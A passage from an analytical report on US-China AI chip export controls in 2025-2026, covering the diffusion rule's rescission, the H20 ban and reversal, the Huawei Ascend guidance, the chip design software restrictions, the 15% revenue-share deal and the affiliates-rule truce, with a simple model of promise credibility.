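- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, each had a cap of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 through 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, at roughly 15,800 points each. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count toward it. Approved cloud companies could exceed the national caps but could keep no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of these countries.

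Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

The rule mattered to China because Chinese companies also obtain American computing power through other countries, by smuggling chips or renting time in foreign data centers. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists limiting adversaries' access among the rule's purposes, along with keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. A cap on chip exports to Malaysia, for example, would have left fewer chips there for Chinese companies to rent.

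On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officers not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." Nobody presented the cancellation as a concession to China, but it left the indirect routes to American chips more open than the rule would have.

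The announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. Commerce maintained that it had only begun the process of removing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the matter. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the diffusion rule remained legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. A company that relied on the press release was therefore taking some risk that a later administration would enforce the rule against it.

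If GAO is right, Congress could use a fast procedure to disapprove a general easing of chip controls within 60 days of receiving the rule, though the president could veto the disapproval. The procedure would not cover a decision about one named company, because the law excludes rules that apply only to particular parties. A president who wanted to avoid a disapproval vote would therefore have a reason to grant relief through individual licenses, which are also the easiest form of relief to revoke.

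*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same BIS rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, formally repealed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026. BIS had promised a replacement in May 2025, but a draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026 without explanation, Tom's Hardware reported. The November rule also required licenses, with an exception for American companies, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the capped group. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia therefore faced the prospect of a cap in January 2025, no cap from May, and a new license requirement 18 months later.

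### The H20 ban

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rules. Its total processing performance is about 2,370, half the main threshold, but its memory moves data about a fifth faster than the H100's.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future," Nvidia (2025) told investors. The same restriction applied to AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

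The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. The concern is plausible because thousands of H20s with fast links between them can work on one task. But the government had defined the restricted chips by features that its published score does not measure, so keeping the H20 under the published limit did not protect Nvidia or its customers.

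Nvidia had little warning. On the day the government contacted the company, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club.

Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchases it had committed to, but it booked a charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. In the quarter that ended on April 27, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales over the following three months.

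Schultz and Weingast's argument about British debt suggests that a promise is safer when the people who would lose from a breach have power over the government. Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world, but losses on this scale did not stop the ban, although Washington agreed in July to let H20 sales resume. Still, nobody had promised China that it could keep buying H20s. The ban shows that obeying the current rules provides little security, but it does not show how Washington treats an explicit promise.

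### The Geneva truce and the warning about Huawei

In May, during a trade dispute with China, Washington also targeted Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese companies' main alternative to Nvidia's. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% in April, and China had begun requiring export licenses for several rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. China's total rare-earth exports then fell by 19%.

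Negotiators met in Geneva on May 10 and 11. In a joint statement the next day, both countries agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States to 30% and China to 10%. China also agreed to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since April 2, which Washington understood to include the rare-earth restrictions.

The Commerce Department's first press release on the diffusion rule was dated May 12, the same day as the Geneva statement. It said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Undermining Trade Talks With Warnings Against Huawei Chips* reports that the department soon removed those words and warned instead of "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The department gave no specific reason for the change, but said generally that the new measures would keep the United States ahead in AI.

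The legal argument is in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies probably designed these chips with American software or made them with equipment based on American technology, so the EAR covers them.
2. Sending the designs to a factory, or the finished chips back to the designer, therefore probably required a US license.
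3. If nobody obtained one, someone broke the rules in making the chips.
4. The EAR forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that such a violation has occurred.

A data center in a third country that installed Ascend chips could therefore face fines, loss of access to American goods or criminal penalties. BIS exempted companies that obtained a chip only to test it. The softer press release changed little, because BIS still presumes in its guidance that the prohibition applies to the three named chips.

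Beijing objected at once. Its commerce ministry acknowledged the new wording but said the guidance's "discriminatory nature" remained, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). It accused Washington of seriously undermining the Geneva consensus. On May 21 it threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the American measure, as Fortune (2025) reported.

On the text alone, Beijing's complaint is weak, because the joint statement contained no American commitment on export controls. Chinese officials may have reasonably understood the truce to mean that neither side would take new hostile steps while it lasted, but they did not have that in writing. Kissinger and Jackson's 1974 letters had similarly allowed each side to believe in a different agreement.

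Perhaps nobody in Washington timed the guidance to follow the talks. GAO's decision gives the web address of the first press release, and the file name in it begins with "05.07." This suggests that officials drafted the release around May 7, before the negotiators met, and that nobody held it back. Poor coordination would lower p, the chance that a deal survives a given year, just as bad faith would, but it is easier to fix. The two governments could agree that one senior office must clear any new measure affecting the deal.

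American officials also gave Beijing different accounts of what the controls were for. At a meeting in South Korea that week, China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, complained that a certain country was stretching the idea of national security too far. An official who attended told Bloomberg that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, replied that the measure protected domestic manufacturing. If that is a real aim of the controls, compute limits would not achieve it, because China could keep to them and still compete with American manufacturers.

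### Five weeks without design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and test the design before a factory makes the chip. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with the German company Siemens, whose EDA business is based in the United States.

Cadence received an is-informed letter from BIS on May 23 requiring licenses for sales of chip design software to China. Synopsys received one on May 29, and Siemens confirmed a similar notice. The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that the software would reach a Chinese military user, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

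Synopsys, which had just announced its quarterly results, suspended its financial forecasts the same day and told its staff in China that it was blocking sales and halting new orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025), a Reuters story. Washington had also ordered many other companies to stop shipping to China without a license, and had revoked licenses some suppliers already held. The affected goods included chipmaking chemicals. Energy companies received letters about ethane, a gas Chinese factories use to make plastics.

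The earlier measures made the software ban especially threatening. In seven weeks, Washington had restricted the American chips that China was buying, discouraged other countries from using Huawei's chips, and cut off tools that Chinese companies needed to design better ones. Beijing's loss from a cutoff, L in the earlier example, would be larger if Washington also attacked China's chip industry when it withdrew the relief.

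The official reason was military risk, but events suggest that Washington was responding to China's limits on rare-earth exports. Washington believed that China was approving these exports too slowly after Geneva, and Ford had closed a Chicago plant for a week in May for lack of magnets. NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* (2025) describes the American restrictions as a response to China's suspension of magnet exports. On May 30 Trump accused China of totally violating the Geneva agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that China had carried it out faithfully and that the United States had disrupted it with new chip controls, the software ban and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

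Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke by phone on June 5, and their negotiators met in London a few days later. Afterward Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Washington would lift the measures it had imposed while rare earths were not arriving. On June 27 China's commerce ministry announced the framework the two sides had confirmed. Under it, China would review and approve export applications that met its legal conditions, and the United States would cancel a set of restrictions (Caixin Global, 2025).

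BIS withdrew the software letters on July 2. Cadence and Synopsys learned that the restrictions had ended "effective immediately," and Cadence began restoring its customers' access (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

### Erratic relief or a prompt trade?

The administration said in May 2025 that it wanted to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Most of its steps in these months fit that aim, including canceling caps on friendly countries, banning the H20, and issuing the warning about Ascend chips. But a Chinese official could still reasonably describe the period as erratic. BIS canceled one rule without repealing it, banned a chip that complied with another, and rewrote a press release within days of issuing it. Beijing could not predict when the next restriction would come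 or which product it would cover.

The software letters fit a different explanation, that Washington delivers relief quickly when China has something to trade. The restrictions ended five days after China announced the framework. The other two measures aimed at China had not changed by then.

| US restriction | What China offered in return | Status on July 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 license requirement | Nothing announced | In force |
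| Ascend guidance | Nothing announced | In force, with a softer press release |
| Design-software letters | Approval of rare-earth exports | Lifted after 34 to 40 days |

The restoration of access to chip design software is some of the best evidence so far that an American promise of relief to China can work. Each government agreed to do something, and Washington did its part. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) also treats lifting the restrictions as part of carrying out a trade deal.

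However, it was an easy promise to keep. American companies wanted the ban lifted, and the research firm Trivium China (2025) thought keeping it would have been disproportionately disruptive. Trivium therefore suspected the ban was a negotiating tactic all along, and doubted that the older chip controls were negotiable. A chips-for-limits deal would require Washington to give up restrictions that many officials value for their own sake.

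China also gained nothing compared with early May. It eased its rare-earth controls and got back software it had been able to buy before the dispute. The new restriction had proved useful to Washington because it could be traded away six weeks later. If American officials drew that lesson, Beijing, even while keeping an existing deal, would have to expect new restrictions whenever Washington wanted something. Washington could draw the same lesson about China's rare-earth controls.

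The London framework did nothing to reduce the military risk that BIS had cited for cutting off design software. Either the risk was never serious or Washington was willing to accept it to get magnets. That is mildly encouraging for a deal, because even restrictions justified by national security can be negotiable. But it makes it harder for Beijing to tell from official explanations what would satisfy Washington.

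The Wall Street Journal reported in June, after the London talks, that Beijing was limiting rare-earth licenses for American manufacturers to six months so it could tighten supplies again if Washington broke its word. The six-month limit raises r, the harm from Chinese retaliation, in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, a + r ≥ b. Suppose breaking the promise is slightly popular at home, so a = −1, and the president's gain from breaking it is b = 5, while r = 8. The promise holds, because a + r = 7, which is more than 5. If new mines and magnet factories outside China then reduce r to 5, a + r falls to 4 and the president has reason to break the promise. Rare earths might therefore protect a chip deal for a few years but not for ten.

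## July to November 2025: H20 sales reopen and Beijing discourages buying

In July 2025, Washington told Nvidia that it would again license H20 sales to China, which it had banned three months earlier. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, but by late January 2026 it had sold about $60 million under the new licenses. This time Washington granted the licenses, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. Their reasons matter for a chips-for-limits deal because a more believable American promise would address only some of them.

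### Why Washington reopened sales

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Trump in Washington and then traveled to Beijing. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted." US officials began reviewing applications late that month, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and granted the first licenses in August. Washington kept its word to Nvidia within weeks, but it had made no public promise to Beijing.

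American officials gave several reasons for reopening H20 sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets (Trivium China, *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China*, 2025). Neither government had announced such a term when they confirmed their June framework. If Lutnick was right, Beijing had won more in those talks than either side admitted at the time.

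Lutnick said the longer-term aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them. Quartz quotes him as saying that China would get only America's "fourth best" chips, and that the US wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that China kept buying.

Lutnick had just told Beijing that dependence was the goal. In the short run, that makes the relief look safer, because a seller who wants customers to depend on him has a reason to keep supplying them. But dependence also increases L, Beijing's loss from a later cutoff. Lutnick's policy also rewards China for improving its own chips, because if Washington always sells something slightly better than Huawei can make, China can buy better Nvidia chips as Huawei improves.

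The July explanations barely addressed the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April, apart from Sacks's suggestion that the chip was out of date. S&P Global reported that members of Congress asked Trump to reconsider.

### The 15% share

On August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). For AMD, the deal covered the MI308. According to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025), Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% "because I'm giving you a release" and that Huang had bargained him down.

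Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited Trump with the idea and said the money could help pay down the national debt (Bloomberg Law, *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China*, 2025). He called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries (Fortune, 2025).

The government's 15% share of H20 revenue is too small to make chip relief more durable, even though the government would lose that money by ending the relief. If H20 sales had continued at $4.6 billion a quarter, the share would have brought in about $2.8 billion a year, while the federal government spends roughly $7 trillion.

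The 15% share also created a new uncertainty for buyers, because a government that charges for relief can later raise the price. Trump later asked for 25% on the H200. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected that the 15% share made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). If Nvidia had passed the whole 15% on to its customers, it would have had to raise prices by about 18% to keep the same revenue per chip.

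### Two legal objections

Under section 4815(c) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Tom's Hardware, which quotes the provision, reports that White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality.

The government's best answer is probably that the payment was not formally a fee. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not list the share as a condition. That distinction is hard to defend because Trump had described the money as payment for the release.

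An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that courts could hear a challenge despite the Act's limits on lawsuits. Unlike Changji Esquel, the textile company that lost its case in 2022, a company charged for a license could point to one clear sentence that BIS had violated.

Nvidia had little reason to sue, though, because it wanted the licenses. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have banned making revenue sharing a condition of any export license.

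The other objection comes from the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In a 1996 case involving IBM, the Supreme Court read this as a strict ban on taxing goods in the course of export, according to a later court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The government can charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to reflect the service. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbor tax on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value, because that value was a poor measure of how much a shipper used the port. A 15% share of revenue has even less to do with the cost of processing a license.

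The government could defend the deal by arguing that these chips are made in Taiwan, so shipping them from there to China is not an export from any American state. It could also call the payment voluntary. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, describes the deal as apparently unconstitutional but says it might technically survive in court.

For the H200, Washington instead required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for a security review and put a 25% tariff on chips entering the country, as Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests this may have been a way to collect the money without breaking the fee ban.

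Legal doubt about the 15% revenue share made the relaxation of controls less secure. If a court had struck down the payment, the licenses might have remained valid, but a president who had granted them for money would have had less reason to renew them.

### What Nvidia sold and whether it paid

Nvidia told investors in August that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses, according to the filing quoted by Capital Brief. In November, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) again said that no regulation had been published, but put the expectation at "15% or more." In May 2026, Nvidia switched to the past tense, writing that the government "did not publish a regulation."

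None of these statements mentions a payment, and the widely publicized 15% deal seems never to have become more than an expectation. Even if Nvidia had paid the full 15% on $60 million, the government would have received only $9 million.

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended on July 27 (Fortune (2025)). In late August, it thought it could sell up to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased (another Fortune (2025) article), but it sold only about $50 million. According to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Total sales reached about $60 million by the end of the fiscal year in January, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

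### Beijing's measures, published and reported

China's government announced only some of its steps against Nvidia's chips. The others are known mainly from journalists' sources.

| Date in 2025 | Chinese agency | Step | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Cyberspace Administration | Summoned Nvidia over H20 security | Official announcement |
| August | Several, including the Cyberspace Administration | Urged companies not to buy H20s | Press reports |
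| September 15 | Antitrust regulator | Issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia | Official announcement |
| Mid-September | Cyberspace Administration | Told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Press report |
| October | Customs | Stepped up checks on chip imports | Press report |
| Early November | Unnamed regulators | Required domestic AI chips in state-funded data centers | Press report |

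About two weeks after Washington reopened sales, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). They cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), they also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, apparently a reference to the Chip Security Act, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

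Congress had not passed the bill, but Nvidia blamed such proposals for prompting China's public questions about the H20 and discouraging customers. This complicates a deal that trades chips for compute limits, because tracking chips is one of the main ways to verify those limits. A shutdown function would also make a broken US promise far more damaging, because Washington could disable chips that would otherwise keep working after a cutoff.

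In the second week of August, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20. Bessent took this as a sign that Chinese officials were worried about Nvidia's chips, which he hoped would become the "bellwether for Chinese technology" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Financial Times then reported that senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark "insulting" and that officials had moved to restrict purchases partly in response. China had been trying for years to move away from foreign chips, as Tom's Hardware noted when relaying the story, so the remark may have sped up the policy but can't explain all of it.

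On September 15, China's antitrust regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to Nvidia's November filing, the regulator reasoned that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them products weakened to comply with US export controls.

Two days later the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to stay within US limits, so selling it required no US license. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports to enforce the advice against buying Nvidia's China-specific chips, and had widened the checks to catch smuggled advanced chips.

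Reuters reported on November 5 that new data centers receiving any state money had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide on projects further along case by case.

Nvidia's November filing partly confirms these reports. The company told investors that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data center products, including those designed for China. This matches the reported advice to buyers, customs checks and data center rule, although Nvidia gave no dates and named no agencies. In its May 2026 filing, the company replaced "restricted" with "discouraged", which might reflect a real easing or just more diplomatic wording.

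### Four explanations for the refusal

Chinese officials may have distrusted American policy, feared security flaws, wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, or been bargaining for something better. These motives can coexist, but each would lead officials to behave differently.

| Motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Distrust of US policy | Restrictions follow American reversals and ease if Washington's promises become more credible |
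| Fear of security flaws | Restrictions are tightest on sensitive systems, including those already running, and ease if Nvidia passes an inspection |
| Protection of chipmakers | Restrictions cover all foreign suppliers and tighten as domestic chips improve |
| Bargaining | Restrictions follow the calendar of the trade talks and ease after an agreement |

Security fears fit the July summons best. Congress was considering location tracking for chips, and a government doesn't need to find a backdoor to worry that a future chip will have one. But the Cyberspace Administration published no evidence of a flaw in the H20. A general suspicion of Nvidia's hardware would also have covered gaming and workstation chips, which the company could still ship to China in spring 2026. The reported data center rule fits this motive badly too. It was strictest for projects that had barely begun, where switching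 suppliers is cheapest, but a backdoor is most dangerous in a finished data center that handles real data.

The early timing fits the bargaining explanation. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. The antitrust finding came while negotiators were meeting in Madrid. Unpublished advice also suits bargaining because officials can drop it without admitting a retreat. However, Reuters reported the data center rule six days after Trump and Xi agreed to a wider trade truce on October 30. If Beijing had mainly wanted leverage for that deal, it should have eased its restrictions then. It could have been holding out for better chips instead, but even after Washington approved the much stronger H200, Nvidia still had no revenue from those licenses by May 2026.

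Protectionism best explains the later measures. The data center rule reportedly covered every foreign AI chip, including AMD's and Intel's, which guaranteed Chinese suppliers a market. A Chinese agency had also announced an action plan endorsing efficiency standards for data center chips, and Nvidia warned that these standards could keep its products out even if Washington lifted all its controls. But protectionism alone doesn't explain why Chinese companies could buy billions of dollars' worth of H20s only months earlier, when China already wanted its own chip industry.

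Between those purchases and the August advice, Washington banned the chip without warning, reversed itself, and said it wanted Chinese developers hooked. These events support the distrust explanation, but distrust alone should lead companies to stockpile. A company that expects to be cut off should buy as many chips as it can while they are available, because the chips will keep working after sales stop.

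Governments and companies may respond to the same distrust differently, however. Imagine ten Chinese companies that can each buy American chips for a gain of 3. Each purchase takes business from domestic chipmakers, and if Washington later cuts off supply, the weaker domestic industry costs every one of the ten companies 1. Let q be the chance of a cutoff. A company deciding alone expects to gain 3 − q from its own purchase, which is always positive, so all ten buy. Each then ends up with

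3 − 10q,

which is negative whenever q is above 30%. A government that puts the risk at 50% would therefore stop purchases that every company wants to make. One that puts it at 10% would allow them.

Beijing had long wanted to protect its chipmakers, and the most convincing account of 2025 is probably that Washington's reversals made it look riskier not to. It isn't possible to tell from the evidence how much each motive contributed. Domestic chips were also improving over the same months, which would have made protection easier whatever Washington did.

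If distrust did matter this much, a stronger American promise could still change Beijing's policy, but only if it lowered q substantially. Washington could instead offer relief that does less harm to Chinese chipmakers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Huawei and others need to make AI chips. Relaxing those controls would strengthen China's chip industry while the relief lasted and leave Beijing less exposed if it ended. This relief would also be harder to get, because it would help the companies that Sacks and Bessent wanted Nvidia to compete against.

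## From September 2025: the affiliates rule and a truce with an expiry date

On September 29, 2025, less than three months after Washington restored Chinese companies' access to chip design software, BIS extended export restrictions to thousands more Chinese companies. China responded with its broadest rare-earth controls yet. By November 10, each government had suspended its new measures for a year. When the year ended, both renewed the suspensions for only two months. This truce is the closest test so far of a chips-for-limits deal, because Washington eased an export control in return for Chinese restraint.

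### How the rule counts ownership

BIS keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Sellers of goods under US jurisdiction need a license to supply a company on it, and BIS often refuses to grant one. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and order through it until BIS added that subsidiary to the list.

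The affiliates rule applies the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed firms together hold at least 50%. BIS gave a worked example when it published the rule in the Federal Register (2025):

- Company A is on the list and needs a license for everything, which BIS will normally refuse. It owns 35% of Company C.
- Company B is on the list with milder terms. It owns 15% of Company C.
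- Neither holds half of Company C, but 35% + 15% = 50%, so the rule covers it. Company A's harsher terms apply, and they would still apply if the two stakes were swapped.
- Company C owns 50% of Company D, so the rule covers Company D as well.

BIS checks each link in the chain separately and doesn't multiply the stakes. The rule covers Company D even though the two listed firms have an economic interest in it of only 50% × 50% = 25%, and it would also cover a half-owned subsidiary of Company D, in which their interest would be 12.5%. If Company A sold one percentage point of Company C, the rule would cover none of these subsidiaries, although BIS would still treat the remaining stakes as a warning sign.

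Sellers have to find out who owns their customers, and an honest mistake is no defense. A seller that knows a listed firm owns part of a customer but can't establish how much must resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a license.

Estimates of the rule's reach come from firms that sell ownership data and so have a reason to prefer large numbers. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 on the list itself. Its count includes firms that had closed, and only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary over the threshold. Sayari's *BIS50 Report* (2025) puts the worldwide total in the tens of thousands. Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon (2025) found thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions.

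Despite these figures, BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save only about 245 license applications. Many of the affiliates presumably bought little from American suppliers, and many sellers would probably have dropped a customer rather than apply for a license.

The rule made little difference to sales of the best AI chips to China, because those sales already needed a license whoever the buyer was. It mattered more for the equipment, parts and software that unlisted Chinese companies could otherwise buy freely.

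### China's response and the Busan meeting

On October 9 China's commerce ministry announced several new export controls. The most ambitious was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made outside China. From December 1, foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts containing them and chipmaking materials if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. A $20,000 motor with $20 of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would need a permit.

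The United States has long applied its own chip controls to foreign-made goods. The Chinese notice also contained a 50% ownership rule. The ministry would normally refuse permits for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares. It would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Negotiators worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur on October 25 and 26, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Washington then dropped the tariff threat, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

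The table gives the main terms as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the affiliates rule for one year | Suspend the October 9 controls and issue general licenses for rare earths and several other minerals |
| Tariffs | Cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points and keep another increase suspended | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 4, 2025 |
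| Shipping | Suspend measures against China's shipping industry for one year | Remove its countermeasures |
| Farm goods | No purchase commitment | Buy 12 million metric tons of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years |
| Chip companies | No separate commitment | End investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain |

Each government tied its suspension of export controls directly to the other's. Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* (2025) describes China's suspension as a response to the American one, while the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* describes BIS as acting in return for China's delay.

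The two governments differed on how much China had conceded. The White House said the general licenses would mean the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. China formally suspended the October measures and, separately, some restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. But the law firm Pillsbury noted at the time that China had announced no change to the licensing system it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths. That system was still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

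### What BIS suspended, and for how long

BIS suspended the affiliates rule rather than repealing it. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) takes the new provisions out of force from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026. The same document contains the instructions for restoring every provision on November 10, 2026, with no end date.

The restrictions would therefore return unless BIS published another rule to stop them. Iran's sanctions waivers had the same weakness, because the relief ended if the president did nothing. BIS took no public comments before issuing the suspension, and it said it would keep evaluating the affiliates while the suspension lasted.

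The Entity List procedure also favors restriction. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. If the affiliates rule returned, a single department could therefore block a subsidiary's request for an exemption.

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to extend the truce by two months, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the extra time would leave more room to negotiate on economic issues. On November 5, five days before the affiliates rule was due to return, BIS filed an extension of the rule's suspension to January 10, 2027.

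China announced matching steps on November 9, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). It extended its pause on the October 2025 mineral controls, a 24% tariff, special port fees and measures against 27 American firms, but kept a 10% tariff in place. On November 24 China also extended to January 27 its pause on some controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reported.

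Some of the relief China granted still depends on official approval. For 16 of the 27 firms, exporters must apply to the commerce ministry before supplying goods with military uses, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. Each government has thus kept the means to restrict trade again.

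Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but did not agree to extend the truce further. The next day Greer, the US trade representative, said China must ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider an extension (EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026)). In early December the affiliates rule was still due to return in January. The two presidents expected to meet in Miami before then (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

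### Soybeans, magnets and new restrictions

Washington had been complaining about minerals for months. Greer told the Senate in July that the United States was not getting enough of them from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). On November 6, Greer and Bessent told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must immediately carry out its commitments on minerals and farm purchases (AsiaOne, 2026, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*).

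The farm complaint is partly justified. In *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*, Good (2026) reports that the Financial Times found China was honoring its soybean pledge but falling short on other products. Purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low. Soybean exports to China also fell by a third, to 14.5 million tons, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the promised 25 million tons, because the pledge covers purchases in a calendar year. By late October, China had bought another 8.2 million tons of the new crop.

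China said that further farm purchases depended on tariff cuts the two sides had agreed on. It also objected to American plans for new tariffs to replace ones that courts had struck down, and said it might adjust its own tariffs in response. In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, a story in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) accuses Washington of continuing to impose or propose restrictions on technology, investment and biotechnology. Chinese experts quoted in the story want Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

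The rare-earth dispute is harder to judge because the White House account of the Busan deal gives tonnages for soybeans but not for rare earths, so there is no published number to check China's deliveries against. China can say that it is processing applications, and Washington can say that too little is arriving. A chip deal could easily produce the same argument with the roles reversed, so a promise of a specific number of chips by a specific date would protect Beijing better than a promise to review license applications.

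### Why Washington kept the suspension

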